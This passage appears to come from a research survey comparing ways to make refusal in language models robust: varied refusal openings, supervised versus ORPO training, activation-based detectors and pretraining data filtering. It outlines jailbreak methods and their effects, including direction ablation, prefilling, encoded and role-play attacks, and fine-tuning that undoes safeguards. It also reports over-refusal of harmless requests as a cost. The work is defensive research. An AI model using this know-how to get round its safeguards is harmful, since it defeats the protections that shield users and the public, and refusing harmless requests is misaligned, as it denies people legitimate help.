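A much easier change is to write more varied refusals for safety tuning. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* linked the single refusal direction partly to stock opening phrases, so varying those phrases might spread refusal over more directions.

The paper measures this spread with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors uses. For the first words of a set of refusals it has a simple form:

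stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common first word)

Forty refusals that all begin with the same word have a stable rank of 1. If they begin with eight different words, each equally common, the stable rank is 8.

Labunets tested the idea by fine-tuning versions of OLMo 2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. He compared the models at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the time. In models trained with more openings, the changes in activations were less concentrated, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals.

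This would take a developer very little effort, but the evidence covers only harmless questions put to one small model that had already learned to refuse before the experiment began. Removing a direction also requires access to the model's internals, so the experiment tested a different attack from a jailbreak prompt. An attacker could remove several directions instead of one, which Labunets left for later work. Varied openings also seem unlikely to help much against prefilling, because the attacker supplies the first words of the response. They might make a single optimised suffix less effective if the suffix works by suppressing one direction, but that would need testing.

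### Choosing how to teach refusal

The training method developers choose for safety tuning affects both how often jailbreaks work and how the network produces refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three methods on three base models: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether each request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that, like DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

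Each cell below gives the success rate of 2,000 jailbreak prompts and then the share of 250 harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
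| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Preference training gave the best protection in all three models, but each model then refused about a third of the harmless requests. Training with reasoning led to fewer unnecessary refusals than ordinary supervised training, with the largest drop in Gemma. It also made answers longer, so they took more compute to generate.

The two supervised methods used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples for training, while ORPO, which requires pairs of answers, used 11,179 prompts built from the safety dataset. The larger amount of safety data could explain some of ORPO's advantage and some of its over-refusal.

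The refusal directions produced by the supervised and preference methods were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. Which components mattered most depended on both the training method and the base model. In Llama, the most important component was an attention head after supervised training and an MLP after training with reasoning. In Qwen, MLPs mattered most under every method.

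*Beyond Shallow Alignment* connects these differences to particular weaknesses. Supervised versions of Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar attacks in ordinary language, while Qwen resisted those better but remained vulnerable to encoded requests. The proposed reason is that attention heads are more sensitive to wording. That is possible, but each type of attack had only about 60 prompts, and the models differ in many other ways. For example, Qwen might be better at reading encoded text.

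The study also finds that none of the methods produces a refusal mechanism that does everything developers would want, which is to work without relying on a few fragile components, stay separate from general ability, and be correctable with small edits. In Llama, steering towards refusal at moderate strength reduced accuracy on a knowledge test to between zero and 4% under all three methods. Gemma's accuracy stayed stable, but editing one of its attention heads did little because many other components had similar effects. A refusal mechanism that is harder for an attacker to remove may therefore also be harder for the developer to repair.

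### Using the harm signal as a detector

A developer can also leave the refusal gate as it is and check the harm signal separately. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard, which can block requests that the model would otherwise answer and identify harmless requests that the model is about to refuse.

Latent Guard classifies prompts using activations the language model has already computed, so it needs no second language model. It caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model built to classify unsafe content, caught only 17.8%. Persuasion is one of the cases where Latent Guard did particularly well. Zhao and colleagues describe it as competitive with Llama Guard overall and better in some cases.

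A detector of this kind can't help when an attack keeps the model from representing the request as harmful. The code attack defeats HARC because it leaves almost no harm signal in the prompt, and it would probably defeat Latent Guard for the same reason.

Prefilling, at the other extreme, leaves the prompt unchanged, so a detector that reads only the prompt is immune to it, as Kwon points out. In his test the detector flagged every attacked request and no ordinary instructions. Ordinary input filters are immune for the same reason, so the result is mainly about where to put a detector.

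The perfect score depended on familiar wording. The detector gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests phrased like its training examples but only 0.49 to harmful requests from another test set. It also flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When Kwon trained the detector on harmful requests from several sources, it caught more of the unfamiliar ones, but false alarms on the harmless requests rose to 64%.

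In *HARC*'s measurements, the harm in a rewritten request became visible once the model began to answer. This suggests checking the answer as well as the prompt. Doing so would catch some requests that look innocent, but the model would start answering them before it was blocked.

Detectors are easy to replace when someone finds a new attack because, like the activation capping described earlier, they act only while the model runs and don't change its weights. This is also their biggest weakness for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the detector.

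### From the origin of a weakness to its remedy

The prefilling attack shows that knowing where a weakness comes from isn't enough to choose a remedy. The tendency to continue a text comes from pretraining, yet the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues added during fine-tuning prevented most harmful continuations. Fixing this weakness during fine-tuning is easier and probably the only sensible option, because a model pretrained without the tendency would be useless.

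An early fix can also help with a weakness that arises later. Maini and colleagues trained models whose refusal weakened during mathematics fine-tuning, long after pretraining. Changing the pretraining text made refusal more durable.

Early interventions are much harder to test and revise. One training run in *Deep Ignorance* took five days on 128 high-end chips (about 15,600 chip-hours), and the computing contract for all of the project's pretraining cost $476,000, even though the models are small by current standards. If a new jailbreak appears, a developer can retrain HARC's added weights or update a detector on the existing model, but changing the pretraining mixture requires repeating pretraining from the start.

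Checking the base model may not be enough either. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the effect of different pretraining on refusal became visible only after DPO. A developer who changes the pretraining text may therefore have to run all of post-training to see whether the change helped.

Filtering pretraining data is most likely to be worth its drawbacks when attackers can get the weights. About 160 examples are enough to undo HARC, while 10,000 steps of fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out. These figures come from different models and measure different things, since HARC protects a model's tendency to refuse and filtering removes facts. Still, someone who controls the weights can undo a safeguard added late in training with far less effort than it takes to find and teach missing expertise. A company that keeps its weights private and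 doesn't let customers fine-tune the model has less need for such a durable safeguard.

The final harmful-answer rates of 8.4% for safety pretraining and 9.2% for HARC on Llama can't be used to judge which intervention is better, because the tests and models differed. The safety pretraining rate is for plain harmful requests to a model of 1.7 billion parameters after mathematics training. The HARC rate is for jailbreaks against a model of 8 billion parameters that wasn't trained on mathematics afterwards.

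Early and late interventions may also affect each other. HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that the model already has, and that signal seems to come largely from pretraining. Removing all harmful text from the pretraining data could therefore weaken the signal that a later intervention relies on. In the one relevant result, Circuit Breaking still worked on the filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues tested, which is mildly reassuring. But Circuit Breaking uses harmful examples to change activations directly and may depend less on an existing harm signal.

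Researchers could test this without new pretraining, because Maini and colleagues released their models. They could apply HARC to the version trained on unfiltered text, the version trained only on the safest text and the version with every ingredient, then run the same jailbreaks on all three before and after ordinary fine-tuning. If HARC worked equally well on all three at first, whether safety pretraining was worth its cost would depend on how much of the protection remained after fine-tuning.
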